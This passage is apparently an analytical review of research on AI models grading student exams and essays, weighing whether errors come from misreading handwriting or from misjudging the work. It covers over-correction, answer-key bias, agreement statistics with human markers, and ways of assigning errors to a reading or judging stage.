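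Masking helps explain how a model can misread more than a third of pages while judging remains the main source of wrong marks. Sun and colleagues treat it as a warning, because a masked error can become harmful when someone reuses the transcription for another purpose, such as giving a student line-by-line feedback or converting a drawn circuit into a list of components and connections for simulation software. Some students also still lost points because of misreading, even with a fairly good reader. Sun and colleagues found that misreadings mostly led to undeserved deductions, and in a separate trial they improved the marks by looking for likely misreadings and regrading the affected solutions.

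### Perfect and flawed physics scripts

In *Using Large Language Models in Physics Education* (2026), Donaldson, Nawaz and colleagues at University College London tried to separate reading from judging without transcribing anything. They prepared two kinds of handwritten answer to 18 undergraduate questions in classical mechanics, electromagnetism and quantum mechanics. The "perfect" scripts were fully correct, and the "imperfect" ones contained common student misconceptions. Five models marked the scripts against a mark scheme, and the researchers compared the results with human marks.

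The perfect scripts were meant to test reading. A correct answer deserves full marks, so a model that deducts marks has probably misread it. The four models that accept images directly had almost no error on these scripts in any of the three subjects. On the imperfect scripts, every model had considerably more error. Donaldson and colleagues conclude that the main limitation is reasoning about partial credit and that transcription is not the problem.

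Their examples show how graders can disagree about partial credit. In an electromagnetism question, a student used 0.16 m instead of the given 0.15 m for the distance between two plates. Gemini 2.5 Flash treated this as a slip, followed the wrong number through the rest of the working and gave 4 marks out of 5. The human marker gave 1, reasoning that the wrong distance invalidated the later results. The model evidently read the number correctly, so the two disagreed about how to mark the mistake, and many examiners would side with the model. On a long quantum mechanics derivation, ChatGPT-4o gave 17 out of 17, while the human marker gave 15 because some definitions were imprecise. When a student left out a required step in a relativity question, all the models gave 7 out of 13 and divided the marks among the parts in the same way.

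Typed work also supports this view. In another part of the study, newer models marked typed answers of varying quality that ChatGPT-4o had written for the same 18 questions. The models had no handwriting to misread, but their marks still differed from the human ones by an average of about 8 percentage points for Gemini 3 Pro, 9 for ChatGPT-5.1 and 13 for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

The perfect scripts are weaker evidence than Donaldson and colleagues suggest, because they can't reveal over-correction. Even a program that gave everyone full marks would make no errors on them. If a student correctly answers x = −0.75, a model that reads the minus sign will give the mark, and so will a model that misses the sign but inserts it because the correct answer has one. Their marks will differ only when another student writes x = 0.75. The second model will then give an undeserved mark, which anyone looking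 only at the marks will mistake for lenient judgement.

The results on the imperfect scripts are compatible with this kind of misreading, in which a model reads correct work where there is none. The models' errors there leaned slightly towards giving too many marks, and ChatGPT-4o, the most accurate model on perfect scripts, was the least accurate of the four image-reading models on imperfect ones. The same pattern would appear if ChatGPT-4o read the mistakes accurately but gave marks anyway. Checking what the models had read on the imperfect scripts would distinguish the two explanations. The results on the perfect scripts do make it unlikely that the models often lose marks for students by dropping a sign or garbling a line. However, this applies only to scripts that the researchers prepared for the purpose, which may have been much easier to read than a tired student's exam or a blurred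 photograph.

Donaldson and colleagues also compared how well each model solved physics problems with how accurately it marked the imperfect scripts. Models that were better at solving text problems made smaller marking errors (a correlation of −0.68), but the relationship was weaker for problems with diagrams (−0.50). They interpret this as evidence that marking depends more on reasoning than on perception. With five models at most, however, a correlation as strong as −0.68 would occur by chance at least one time in five. Newer models also tend to be better at both reading and reasoning, so the correlation isn't enough to tell which of the two improved the marking.

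The fifth model, DeepSeek-V3.2, doesn't fit their interpretation. It solved between 97 and 100 percent of the text problems, depending on the subject, and graded typed answers about as accurately as ChatGPT-5.1. But it graded handwritten scripts badly, whether they were perfect or imperfect. It couldn't take images directly and relied on a separate tool to convert them to text. The misreading view would predict that a model with good judgement but poor transcription would grade handwritten work badly.

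### Essays, where legibility matters less

If misjudgement is a large problem separate from transcription error, it should also appear in work that is easy to read. A project led from Cambridge compared AI and human marks for 761 psychology essays that 125 undergraduates submitted at three British universities between 2022 and 2025. OpRaise's *AI in University Assessment* (2026) reports the results for Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Flash and a weighted average of the three.

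OpRaise doesn't state whether students typed the essays, and some may have been handwritten. According to the University of Cambridge's *AI not yet good enough to mark university essays* (2026), the 133 Cambridge essays all came from invigilated exam halls, the 456 from Manchester Metropolitan were all coursework, and the 172 from Nottingham were a mixture. In its assessment framework for 2023–24, the University of Cambridge (2023) assumed that students would write in-person exams by hand, except in clinical medicine and some approved pilots. By 2024–25, it was holding some invigilated exams on computers. The Manchester Metropolitan coursework was almost certainly typed, but the Cambridge essays could have been typed or handwritten.

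Handwriting can't explain the results, though, because AI and human marks agreed least at Manchester Metropolitan, where the essays were surely typed. The averaged AI mark fell in the same degree class as the human mark for 63 percent of the Cambridge essays, 53 percent of those from Nottingham and 35 percent of those from Manchester Metropolitan. The researchers suspect that the difference came from the range of marks, which was narrowest at Cambridge and widest at Manchester Metropolitan.

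The errors also had patterns that misreading wouldn't produce. All three models pulled marks towards the middle. On average, they gave several points less than the human marker to an essay the human had marked at 75 out of 100, and several points more to one marked at 50. They also gave higher marks to essays that were longer or had more varied vocabulary and more complex sentences, though these features had almost no relationship with the human marks. The researchers tried 27 prompts per model, some with the full rubric, the expected distribution of marks or an explicit warning about this bias. The pull towards the middle remained even with the best prompts.

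Even a perfect marker's scores would be somewhat closer to the middle than human examiners' scores. Human essay marks are partly luck, so the essays that got 75 include many that a different examiner would have marked a little lower. But this probably can't explain the most extreme case, in which Gemini's marks for the Cambridge essays had less than half the spread of the human ones.

*Can GenAI be trained to mimic human markers of extended written assignments* tested two versions of ChatGPT on 50 undergraduate bioscience essays, with a similar result. Times Higher Education's *AI tends to mark students’ essays higher than humans* reports that ChatGPT tended to give weaker essays higher marks than humans did, and stronger essays lower marks. It also reports that the AI and human marks for one essay differed by 40 points out of 100.

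These studies show that models can misjudge work they read correctly, but they don't measure how errors on a handwritten calculus exam divide between misreading and misjudgement. OpRaise chose psychology because psychology essays call for judgement about evidence and argument, and human examiners often disagree about them. In that respect, the essays are more like the reading comprehension questions in Tan and colleagues' study than like calculus.

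## The view that a one-call grader cannot be divided

The misreading view and the misjudgement view both assume that a grader reads the page before judging it, so that every error begins in one stage or the other. A two-stage grader is designed to work this way. A one-call grader usually has access to the answer key while it reads, and it may report the expected answer instead of what the student wrote. On this view, judgement is partly responsible for such a misreading, so calling it a "transcription error" does not identify its source.

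Suppose a student solving 4x + 9 = 6 reaches 4x = −3, then forgets the minus sign and writes x = 0.75. The key ends in x = −3/4. The grader reports that the student found x = −0.75 and gives the mark. It may have read a smudge in front of the 0 as a minus sign because the key has one. Or it may have judged from the earlier lines that the student had solved the equation, and described the last line to fit. The first explanation sounds like a reading error and the second like a judging error, but the output is the same.

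Levine and colleagues sorted errors by reading the model's output text, so they would probably have counted both as transcription errors. One of their examples has the same ambiguity. A student uploaded a sideways photo of a page about projecting one vector onto another. The model wrote out a full solution, described the circled answer as equivalent to the instructor's key, and ticked the rubric item for a bad photo. The correct answer it reported wasn't on the page, so it must have come from the key or from the model's own solution.

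The sideways photo probably also contributed, since the model might have read the student's real answer from an upright one. It would have had little to build a correct answer from without the problem and the key. If the error required both conditions, it cannot be attributed to a single stage.

The modest version of this argument is that we can't tell from a grader's output text why it misreported the page. The bolder version is that reading and judging are not separate processes in a single call, so the error can't be assigned to one or the other. Both versions depend on expectations changing what models report seeing, which several studies have tested.

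### Describing work that contains mistakes

Lucy, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Aftermath of DrawEduMath*, tested 11 vision models released in 2025 on 2,030 images of pupils' handwritten and hand-drawn answers to school maths problems. Each image showed the problem beside the pupil's response. The models answered questions about the response, 79 percent of which were only about what was on the page, such as how many triangles the pupil had drawn. Teachers' answers and captions served as the reference, and three language models voted on whether each answer matched it. The models were not grading, and Lucy and colleagues don't describe giving them an answer key.

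All 11 models described pupils' work less accurately when it contained a mistake. Some problems might simply be harder, both for pupils to solve and for models to read, so Lucy and colleagues compared correct and mistaken responses to the same problem. They used a regression that gives each problem its own baseline:

> accuracy = baseline for the problem + β × (1 if the response is correct, 0 if not) + residual

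The models were 6 to 10 percentage points more accurate on correct responses than on mistaken responses to the same problem (the estimate of β ranged from 0.06 for GPT-5 to 0.10 for Llama 4 Scout).

Pupils who make mistakes might also submit messier pages. To control for this, the lead author redrew 336 responses with a digital pen, one correct and one mistaken for each of 168 problems, keeping everything in its original position. Four models then answered questions about the redrawn images. They generally did better than on the originals, but the performance gap between correct and mistaken work remained.

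| Model | Gap on original images | Gap on redrawn images |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 8.9 points | 9.6 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 10.0 points | 5.8 points |
| GPT-5 | 5.5 points | 4.3 points |
| Llama 4 Scout | 9.2 points | 7.3 points |

Messiness may explain some of Claude's gap, but it doesn't seem to explain Gemini's.

Lucy and colleagues suggest that the models are biased toward correct solutions. In one example, a pupil drew 12 squares to represent cups of red paint, and the model reported 9, the number that pupils with correct solutions drew. They then checked how often the models' wrong descriptions of mistaken work matched what most pupils with correct solutions had done. The share ranged from 29 percent (Gemini 2.5 Pro) to 35 percent (Claude Sonnet 4.5).

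Some of those matches may not come from expectation. If a question has only two plausible answers, a wrong description of mistaken work will often match the correct answer whatever caused the error, and Lucy and colleagues don't compare their figures with a chance rate. About two thirds of the wrong descriptions didn't match the correct solution. Expectation could also contribute to the gap by making the models look better than they are on correct work. A model that makes little use of the page and describes the standard solution will usually be right when the pupil has followed that solution.

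The models did worst on questions about whether the work was correct. Lucy and colleagues tested whether they did better when the prompt included a teacher's written description of the student's response, leaving out images whose descriptions revealed the errors. The models' answers improved, but they were still less accurate than their answers to other types of question without a description. Descriptions that the models wrote themselves helped nearly as much as the teachers' did. Some of the difficulty therefore lies in judging the work, even with a reliable description of it. But the models still had the image and may have relied on it over the teacher's description, so the test doesn't fully isolate judging.

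If the models assumed that all work was correct, they would mostly overlook mistakes. Some did, but others reported mistakes that weren't there, and models from the same developer differed in which error they tended to make. An expectation of correct work may therefore affect how a model describes a page without making it grade leniently.

### Over-correction without an answer key

When a model over-corrects, it hides the mistake that the grader is supposed to find. This can have little effect on common measures of transcription quality. BLEU, for example, scores a transcription by how many short sequences of symbols or words it shares with a reference. If a student forgot a minus sign in a ten-line solution and the model adds it, nearly all the sequences still match.

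Seong, Liermann and colleagues (2026), in *When VLMs 'Fix' Students*, proposed a score called PINK, in which a language model grades the transcription against a rubric that explicitly penalises over-correction. They used it to evaluate 15 vision models on FERMAT, a collection of handwritten school maths solutions with deliberate mistakes. The ranking differed substantially from BLEU's. PINK penalised GPT-4o heavily for aggressive over-correction, while Gemini 2.5 Flash was the most faithful transcriber. Human experts preferred PINK's assessments 55 percent of the time and BLEU's 39.5 percent, a fairly modest margin. PINK also relies on a language model's judgement, which can be wrong.

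Models over-correct even when they aren't told what problem the student was solving. In *OmniHandwritingOCR*, Guo, Zhang and Jiang (2026) tested 13 systems on 77,572 images of handwriting, including sections of more than 6,000 students' maths answer sheets. They asked the systems only for the text and formulas in the image, and provided neither the problem nor a solution. For the answer sheets and a set of Chinese compositions, human annotators checked the reference transcriptions in two rounds and kept the writers' mistakes.

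Some of the systems corrected those mistakes anyway. They also added plausible intermediate steps and explanations, and left out symbols that were hard to read. Guo and colleagues give examples of the corrections from Qwen2.5-VL-72B and InternVL3-78B but don't report how often they occurred. Their overall error rates don't show this either, because they combine over-correction with every other kind of misreading. There was plenty of ordinary misreading too. On the hardest multi-line formulas, the best system scored only 56 percent on a measure of similarity to the reference, where 100 percent is an exact match.

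Lee, Ak and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLMs Read or Rewrite?*, isolated the effect by using printed text, where legibility isn't a problem. They altered about 5 percent of the characters on 1,455 pages in English, Chinese and Korean, and asked 15 systems to transcribe them. In one version, they scrambled the middle letters of some English words. Restoring the original word accounted for 59 percent of the errors on scrambled words made by olmOCR-2-7B, a model specialised for documents, and 24 percent of those made by GPT-5.4-mini. It accounted for none of the errors made by Gemini 3 Flash or by two traditional text recognisers, which have no language model.

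Gemini 3 Flash was also the most accurate model in Levine and colleagues' study, where its errors included correct answers that were not on the page. It may transcribe clear print accurately and still fill in blurred handwriting from the answer key, but prose and mathematics differ too much for the two results to show whether it does.

Lee and colleagues also examined the internal processing of one small model, Qwen3-VL-4B, while it read single highlighted words. At some points in its processing, the model gave about twice as much weight to the part of the image containing a scrambled word as to the same word spelled normally. It had evidently detected the scrambling, yet it sometimes answered with the normal spelling. Of the 20 scrambled words it restored, 19 were in the quarter of cases where its internal representation differed least from the one for the normal spelling. When Lee and colleagues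 replaced the letters at random, leaving no recognisable word, the model never gave the original.

This result supports the modest version of the argument, because the model took in the altered letters but output something else, and nobody could have known that from its answer. It counts against the bolder version, because the researchers could partly trace where the change happened by examining the model's internal processing. They did this with one open model reading one word at a time. Instructors who use a commercial grader have only its output.

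Two-stage graders can over-correct too, because the transcribing model may write what it expects to see. In their calculus study, Yu and colleagues gave the transcribing model the problem statement, and it sometimes wrote a full solution when an answer box was empty or nearly empty. It also occasionally corrected students' mistakes. After they told it not to correct anything, this still happened in fewer than 2 percent of their samples. Unlike a one-call grader, though, a two-stage grader saves a transcription that would show that the reading stage introduced the change.

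### Which way the errors fall

If an answer key biases a grader towards reading the expected answer, its misreadings should tend to favour students. Two of the studies already described seem to fit this. Levine and colleagues' one-call grader had the key, and their best model, Gemini 3 Flash, made 2.5 false positives for every false negative. Sun and colleagues apparently gave the key only to their marking model, and the transcribing models' misreadings mostly lowered students' marks.

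The key may have caused the difference, but there are simpler explanations. About 72 percent of the solutions in the circuit study were correct, and misreading a correct solution can lower its mark or leave it unchanged, but can't raise it. Even random misreadings would therefore mostly hurt students.

The 2.5 to 1 figure also depends heavily on one question. Gemini made about 155 false positives and 62 false negatives across the five questions, as estimated from the paper's rounded percentages. The exam question on vector projection accounts for about 109 of the false positives and 24 of the false negatives. The other four questions together had about 46 false positives and 38 false negatives, which is close to even. Some of the vector question's false positives may be wrong ticks on its "Blurry or bad photo" item, which gain the student nothing.

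GPT-5.1 used the same prompt and keys, and by the same estimates it made 183 false positives and 190 false negatives. Some of its false negatives were rubric errors, which may have hidden a bias in its misreadings. Levine and colleagues don't report the direction of misreadings and rubric errors separately, so we can't tell from their results whether the key made the models read more generously.

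### The same exams with and without the answers

Grabowski (2026), in *Towards Fully Automated Exam Grading*, ran a direct test by having five vision models read the same 61 exams with and without the correct answers in the prompt. Students had worked out their answers on paper and then entered each one as a single capital letter in a printed table, for a total of 3,141 letters.

The models only had to report which letters the student had written, and the marks came from comparing those letters with the official solution. No model applied a rubric, so the expected letters could affect the marks only by changing how the models read the student's letters.

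| Model | Correct answers refused, without key | Correct answers refused, with key | Wrong answers accepted, without key | Wrong answers accepted, with key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 52 | 14 | 1 | 11 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 48 | 12 | 1 | 16 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 137 | 37 | 4 | 32 |
| GPT-5.2 | 144 | 27 | 5 | 80 |
| Grok-4.3 | 239 | 39 | 1 | 193 |

Without the key, nearly all the errors lowered students' marks. Random misreading would produce this pattern, because a misread letter rarely matches the correct answer. With the key, every model rejected far fewer correct answers and accepted more wrong ones. GPT-5.2 and Grok-4.3 went from almost never accepting a wrong answer to making most of their errors in the student's favour.

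Grabowski emphasises that Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite rejected only 0.58 percent of correct answers when it had the key, down from 2.17 percent without it. It also accepted 11 wrong answers, reporting the right letter when the student had written a wrong one. The exams contained about 2,390 correct answers but only about 750 wrong ones, so those 11 were 1.5 percent of the wrong answers. GPT-5.2 accepted 11 percent of the wrong answers, and Grok-4.3 accepted 26 percent.

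This is good evidence for the premise that knowing the answer changes what a model reports seeing. It also supports the main reply to the view, that context makes reading better as well as worse. Four of the five models made far fewer marking errors with the key. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's total fell from 53 to 25 and GPT-5.2's from 149 to 107, while Grok-4.3's hardly changed (240 to 232). The models also identified more of the students' letters correctly, with GPT-5.2's accuracy rising from 93.6 to 95.6 percent. But the whole gain came from correct answers. Every model misread more of the wrong answers when it had the key, as calculated by subtracting the refused correct answers from all the misread letters. The number rose from about 58 to 112 for GPT-5.2 and from about 23 to 37 for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite.

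Context may also help with longer work. Yu and colleagues recommend stating the problem in the transcription prompt because it lets the model resolve ambiguous handwriting. Around 88 percent of their transcriptions, across thousands of submissions, were fully correct or good enough to mark from. They attribute GPT-4.1-mini's advantage over MathPix, which aims at literal transcription, to its use of context. But they didn't report a comparison with and without the problem statement, so Grabowski's evidence is more direct.

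The experiment also weakens the stronger claim that nothing in a single call can be divided. Grabowski changed one input, the answer key, and measured its effect on reading. With the key, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite accepted 10 more wrong answers and refused 38 fewer correct ones. These are net changes and may include some variation between runs, but an outsider can use them to estimate how much expectation contributes to a grader's errors overall. Comparing the two runs letter by letter would also flag the answers where the key may have made a difference. Grabowski considered using such a check to catch wrongly accepted answers, but thought it unnecessary because Gemini made so few of these errors.

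A transcription error is also an error in the output, whatever caused it. If a grader reports x = −0.75 and the page has x = 0.75, a teacher can see the mistake without knowing how the model made it. Levine and colleagues' count of misreadings is still useful as a count of errors in which the model misreported the page. It is weaker support for their suggestion that better images may help more than better prompts, because some of those errors might also have disappeared if the prompt hadn't included the key.

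Results for worked solutions could differ from those for single letters. A letter in a table has almost no context, so the key may help more there than in a derivation, where the surrounding lines already limit what a smudged symbol could be. But a derivation gives the model many more places to repair a student's mistake. Grabowski's exams also came from a single institution.

Grabowski used an example grading scale to estimate how Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's errors would affect final grades. Without the key, 12 of the 61 exams would have received a lower grade than they deserved and none a higher one. With the key, three would have received a lower grade and four a higher one. Grabowski considers undeserved credit the less serious error and proposes sending students their results and asking them to respond only if a correction would raise their grade. Of the seven students misgraded with the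 key, only the three with lower grades would have a reason to complain.

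## The view that only the final marks matter

An examiner who can't tell whether a one-call grader misread or misjudged an answer may decide that it doesn't matter, because an undeserved deduction does a student the same harm whatever caused it. Nobody asks human markers to report what they read separately from how they judged it. Exam boards usually check a human marker by having someone else mark the same scripts and comparing the results. On this view, they should check an AI grader the same way. The method works for any design of grader, and it doesn't count masked errors, which change nobody's mark.

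Testing organisations have long evaluated automated essay scoring like this. The usual thresholds come from Williamson, Xi and Breyer (2012), in *A Framework for Evaluation and Use of Automated Scoring*, who worked at the American testing organisation ETS. Their ETS colleagues Casabianca, McCaffrey and colleagues (2023), in *Exploration of the Proportional Reduction in Mean-Squared Error for Evaluating Automated Scores*, describe how testers apply them:

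1. The automated and human scores should have a correlation or a quadratic weighted kappa of at least 0.70.
2. Agreement between the machine and a human should be less than 0.10 below the agreement between two humans.
3. The average automated score should be within 0.15 standard deviations of the average human score.

Quadratic weighted kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. It weights each disagreement by the square of its size, so a two-point difference counts four times as much as a one-point difference. The 0.70 threshold is fairly lenient, since a correlation of 0.70 means the automated scores account for only about half the variance in the human scores.

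### Agreement with human markers

In *Human-in-the-Loop LLM Grading for Handwritten Mathematics Assessments*, a study in Brussels, Vanhoyweghen, Holst and colleagues (2026) compare AI and human marking in roughly this way. They used GPT-5.1 to mark ten-minute class tests in two undergraduate courses. The model received the question, a worked solution, a grading key and an image of the student's answer, and marked each answer out of 10 five times. A human grader then reviewed the model's marks and reasons and set the final mark.

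To test the system, two experienced graders marked the same 30 answers to each of six questions. They did some of the marking unaided and some with the model's marks in front of them. The table gives the quadratic weighted kappas, using the median of GPT-5.1's five marks.

| Question | Two humans, unaided | GPT-5.1 and first grader | GPT-5.1 and second grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test 3, question 2A | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.50 |
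| Test 3, question 2B | 0.70 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Test 4, question 1 | 0.96 | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| Test 4, question 2A | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.87 |
| Test 5, question 1 | 0.84 | 0.91 | 0.89 |
| Test 5, question 2A | 0.82 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

Eleven of the twelve comparisons with GPT-5.1 meet the first two thresholds. In the exception, the graders had required a step that the grading key didn't mention.

However, the graders in the last two columns had seen GPT-5.1's marks before giving their own, which probably moved their marks closer to the model's. The unaided marking is a fairer test, and the median disagreement there was one point out of 10, both between two humans and between a human and GPT-5.1. That is good evidence for the system, although about 3 percent of the comparisons with GPT-5.1 showed larger gaps than any between the human graders. Vanhoyweghen and colleagues rely on the human check to catch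 these. Even with that check, the system reduced marking time by about 23 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1 to 41 percent.

The calculus deployment at UC Irvine was much larger. Yu and colleagues compared the AI's marks with teaching assistants' marks on 3,945 answers. The AI gave 0.40 points less on average, and the differences had a standard deviation of 1.12 points. Depending on the quiz, 68 to 86 percent of its marks were within one point of the teaching assistant's. More than twenty reviewers, from high-school students to graduate students, also scored 3,851 answers using the AI's rubrics. Over 90 percent of their scores were within one point of the AI's.

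"Within one point" is a loose standard for short questions, and some of these were worth only three or four points. On a four-point question, a program that gave everyone 3 would be within one point of every mark from 2 to 4. The reviewers also examined the AI's reasoning and judged 10.67 percent of its evaluations incorrect.

Yu and colleagues also used agreement to choose between versions of their grader. On the harder quizzes, they marked each answer with two rubrics and found that keeping the higher mark brought the AI's marks closest to the teaching assistants'. An instructor can make this kind of improvement without knowing what caused any of the errors. But if some students lose marks because the AI misreads their work, more generous marking may correct the average by giving extra marks to other students.

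On 20 papers from AlGhamdi's computer graphics exam, the AI's totals had a correlation of 0.97 with the human ones, the highest in these studies. But the AI's totals were 0.68 marks higher on average, about 0.24 standard deviations of the human marks, which is over the 0.15 limit. AlGhamdi calculated these figures after comparing the two sets of marks and revising eighteen of them, including eight human marks raised to match the AI's. On another 15 papers, where AlGhamdi revised nothing, the AI's totals differed from the human ones by an average of 1.45 marks out of 20, compared with 0.85 on the first 20. With so few papers, some of that difference could be chance.

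The premise that students receive only marks doesn't fit the same exam, where they also received written feedback. On the drawing question, the AI's marks agreed fairly well with the human ones (a weighted kappa of 0.74), but the AI accurately explained the mistake in only 3 of the 11 cases where a student had lost marks.

### Choosing which marks to check

An examiner can also use marks alone to help decide which of an AI's decisions to trust. When Kortemeyer and colleagues had GPT-5 mark the open-ended questions in 342 calculus exams at ETH Zurich, its totals matched the teaching assistants' with an R² of about 0.85. This is a correlation of about 0.92, far above the usual threshold, but the researchers considered it good enough only for low-stakes feedback. They therefore tested a filter that accepts some of GPT-5's marks and sends the rest to a human.

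The filter estimates how likely each student is to earn each rubric item:

> p = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the student's ability, b is the item's difficulty, and a is how sharply the item separates stronger students from weaker ones. The filter estimates all three from the AI's marks, because an examiner using it in practice would have no human marks yet. It then measures the gap between p and the AI's mark, on a scale from 0 to 1. If a student has a 90 percent chance of earning the mark for an item and GPT-5 gives zero, the gap is 0.9 and a human checks the decision. If the chance was 20 percent, the gap is 0.2 and the filter may accept the AI's mark.

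With a maximum gap of 0.3, the filter accepted 81 percent of the decisions and R² rose to about 0.89. A stricter version lowered the maximum gap to 0.2 and also sent humans every item to which GPT-5 had given little or no credit. R² then reached about 0.95, but humans had to mark around 70 percent of the items. These figures treat every decision by a teaching assistant as correct.

The filter flagged both kinds of error. Some of the suspicious marks came from illegible handwriting. Another came from a strong student who made a sign error and then continued correctly from the wrong result. The teaching assistant gave credit for the later work, but GPT-5 didn't. A human reviewing the flagged items would have corrected the marks without needing to classify the errors.

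This kind of filter is worse at catching errors that affect one student throughout an exam. If GPT-5 misreads a student's handwriting on every page, the student's marks will be low everywhere. The filter will then estimate a low ability for that student, and each undeserved zero will look normal. The stricter version avoids this by having a human check all the zeros, which is partly why it saves so little work.

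### What stable marks establish

Marking the same answer repeatedly is another check that doesn't require splitting the grading into stages. Song, Oh and Kim (2026), in *Image-native automated scoring of handwritten mathematical responses*, tested OpenAI's o1 on 408 published answers from Advanced Placement Calculus, an American exam that lets high-school students earn university credit. They had o1 mark each answer seven times from an image and the official rubric, without a model solution.

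Its marks were very consistent across the seven runs, with a Cronbach's alpha of 0.99 out of a maximum of 1. That figure describes the seven runs taken together, and the standard formula puts the reliability of a single run at about 0.93. The median of the seven marks matched the official score exactly on 83 percent of the answers, with a quadratic weighted kappa of 0.88.

The other 69 answers show why stability isn't enough. The model's median mark was too high on 52 of them and too low on 17. One answer had an official score of 0, but o1 gave it 4 points in six of the seven runs. Song and colleagues attribute this to ambiguous notation and a scattered layout, which the model interpreted too favourably. An instructor who saw only the seven marks would probably have trusted the 4.

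Stable marks show that a student's result doesn't depend much on when the model happened to run. But a grader that misses the same faint minus sign every time also gives stable marks. Unstable marks aren't a dependable sign of error either. Vanhoyweghen and colleagues looked for a level of disagreement among GPT-5.1's five marks that would separate real errors from harmless variation, and found none that worked reliably.

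### Two graders with the same accuracy

The main objection to judging a grader by its final marks is that graders with the same overall accuracy can make very different errors. Suppose 200 students take an exam with ten rubric items, each worth one mark, and 20 of the students have untidy handwriting. Two AI graders each get 95 percent of the 2,000 decisions right, and they err only by withholding marks that students earned.

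The first grader has a 5 percent chance of error on every decision. Most students lose one mark or none, and only about two of the 200 lose three or more. The second grader marks the 180 tidy scripts perfectly and makes all 100 of its errors on the 20 untidy ones, so those students lose an average of five marks out of ten.

| | Errors spread at random | Errors on untidy scripts |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions correct | 95% | 95% |
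| Average error in a student's total | 0.5 marks | 0.5 marks |
| Students with exactly the right total | about 60% | 90% |
| Average loss, tidy handwriting | 0.5 marks | 0 marks |
| Average loss, untidy handwriting | 0.5 marks | 5 marks |

The first two rows can't distinguish the graders, and the third makes the second grader look better. A statistic that squares the errors would favour the first grader, because squaring gives large losses more weight. So the choice of statistic matters even if we ignore the stages. Casabianca and colleagues saw such a conflict on a real test item. Kappa was 0.86 and the average automated score was almost identical to the average human score, but the automated scores reduced error by only 25 percent compared with predicting the average score for everyone.

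If 40 of next year's 200 students had untidy handwriting, the first grader would still be 95 percent accurate, while the second would fall to 90 percent. A worse camera could have a similar effect by making tidy handwriting harder to read. A new rubric could lower either grader's accuracy, and the old figure wouldn't show by how much.

The accuracy of real AI graders also depends on the mix of students. In Song and colleagues' study, o1 matched the official score on 99.3 percent of answers from high-performing students and on 75 percent of those from the medium and low groups. At those rates, its accuracy would be about 94 percent in a class with four fifths high performers and about 80 percent in a class with one fifth. Donaldson and colleagues found a similar gap between perfect and flawed physics scripts.

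### Breaking the results down by group

Defenders of the marks-only view can reply that examiners should report accuracy for each group of students and each setting. Examiners could then find the second grader's bias from its accuracy, 100 percent on tidy scripts and 50 percent on untidy ones, without asking whether it misread or misjudged anything. This reply fits the original framework, in which Williamson and colleagues ask for evidence about subgroups and different tasks and test forms, as well as overall agreement.

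New Zealand's qualifications authority already has its automated marking of a national writing assessment checked this way. *NZQA Automated Text Scoring (ATS) review* (Dong and Darr, 2026) compared the system's scores with human marks on 32,406 answers and found a quadratic weighted kappa of 0.872 for total scores. It found no substantial differences in agreement by gender, between Māori and other students, between Pacific and other students, or by the school system's index of disadvantage. The system marks text, not images of handwriting, but an exam board could check either kind of marking the same way.

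However, examiners can only compare groups they have thought to record. Student records often include gender but don't usually include legibility. To find the second grader's bias, someone would have to rate the handwriting, and would probably do so only if they already suspected a reading problem.

An instructor would also need to check enough scripts. In a random sample of 20 of the 200, there would be about an 11 percent chance that none were untidy, and the second grader would then appear perfect. Even a typical sample would include only two untidy scripts.

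Graham and colleagues found that human markers tend to mark untidy work down. If the AI does the same, the two may agree closely on the scripts they both mark unfairly.

A breakdown by setting covers only the settings that someone has tested. Dong and Darr recommend validating the New Zealand system again before using it for any other assessment standard. At Irvine, Yu and colleagues left one teaching assistant's section out of all their analyses because stray lines on the scans had interfered with how the system found and extracted the students' work. That was reasonable for a study of normal use, but an instructor with a faulty scanner can't use their agreement figures to judge how accurate the marks would be.

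## How an error can be assigned to a stage

A grader's marks alone can't show how many of its errors come from reading and how many from judging, however many scripts it marks. Suppose two graders mark answers to the equation whose solution is x = −0.75. The first misreads the sign on 10 percent of scripts, adding or dropping a minus, but always judges correctly based on what it has read. The second reads every sign correctly but makes the wrong decision on 10 percent of scripts. Both refuse the mark to 10 percent of the students who wrote −0.75 and give it to 10 percent of those who wrote 0.75. Giving both graders correct transcriptions would distinguish them, because the first would stop making errors and the second would make as many as before.

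A formula covers the general case. If t stands for one possible transcription of a script, then

> P(mark | script) = Σₜ P(t | script) × P(mark | t)

A student's overall chance of getting the mark is a sum over every possible reading t of the script. Each term is the chance that the grader reads the script as t, multiplied by the chance that it gives the mark to work that reads t. Suppose a grader reads −0.75 correctly 90 percent of the time and otherwise reads it as 0.75. It gives the mark to 95 percent of the answers it reads as −0.75 and to 2 percent of those it reads as 0.75. A student who wrote −0.75 then gets the mark with probability 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.02, or about 0.86. We can estimate only this total from the marks, and many combinations of reading and judging probabilities produce the same total.

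The formula includes a sum because a model may read the same page differently each time. Yu and colleagues had GPT-4.1-mini transcribe a calculus solution three times without telling it to leave mistakes alone. The student had written 3 + 2 = 6, and on the third run the model silently corrected the arithmetic.

The formula holds only if the script affects the mark solely through the transcription. A two-stage grader meets this condition because its marking model never receives the image. A one-call grader may not, since it can write "x = −0.75" and still withhold the mark because of something else in the image, such as a line through the answer. The second factor then becomes P(mark | t, script), and correcting the transcription won't necessarily correct the mark.

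Reading is a separate stage only if P(t | script) stays the same when the answer key changes. Grabowski found that it doesn't, since models reported different letters from the same pages when they had the key. *Hybrid E-Assessment in Higher Education* (2026) describes a system that checks for this by sending each table of answers to a model twice, once with the correct solution and once without, and comparing the results before awarding points.

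Researchers and instructors have four main ways to tell whether a grading error arose in transcription or in applying the rubric. They can read the transcription in the model's output, replace it with a correct one, run the same model in two stages, or give the model the same work in print.

### Reading what the model wrote

The simplest test is to compare the page with the model's account of it, as Levine and colleagues did. This needs no further runs and works on any grader that writes down what it read. But it assumes that the model based its mark on that account.

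Researchers call a written explanation faithful if it reflects what produced the answer. Several recent studies suggest that vision models' explanations are often unfaithful.

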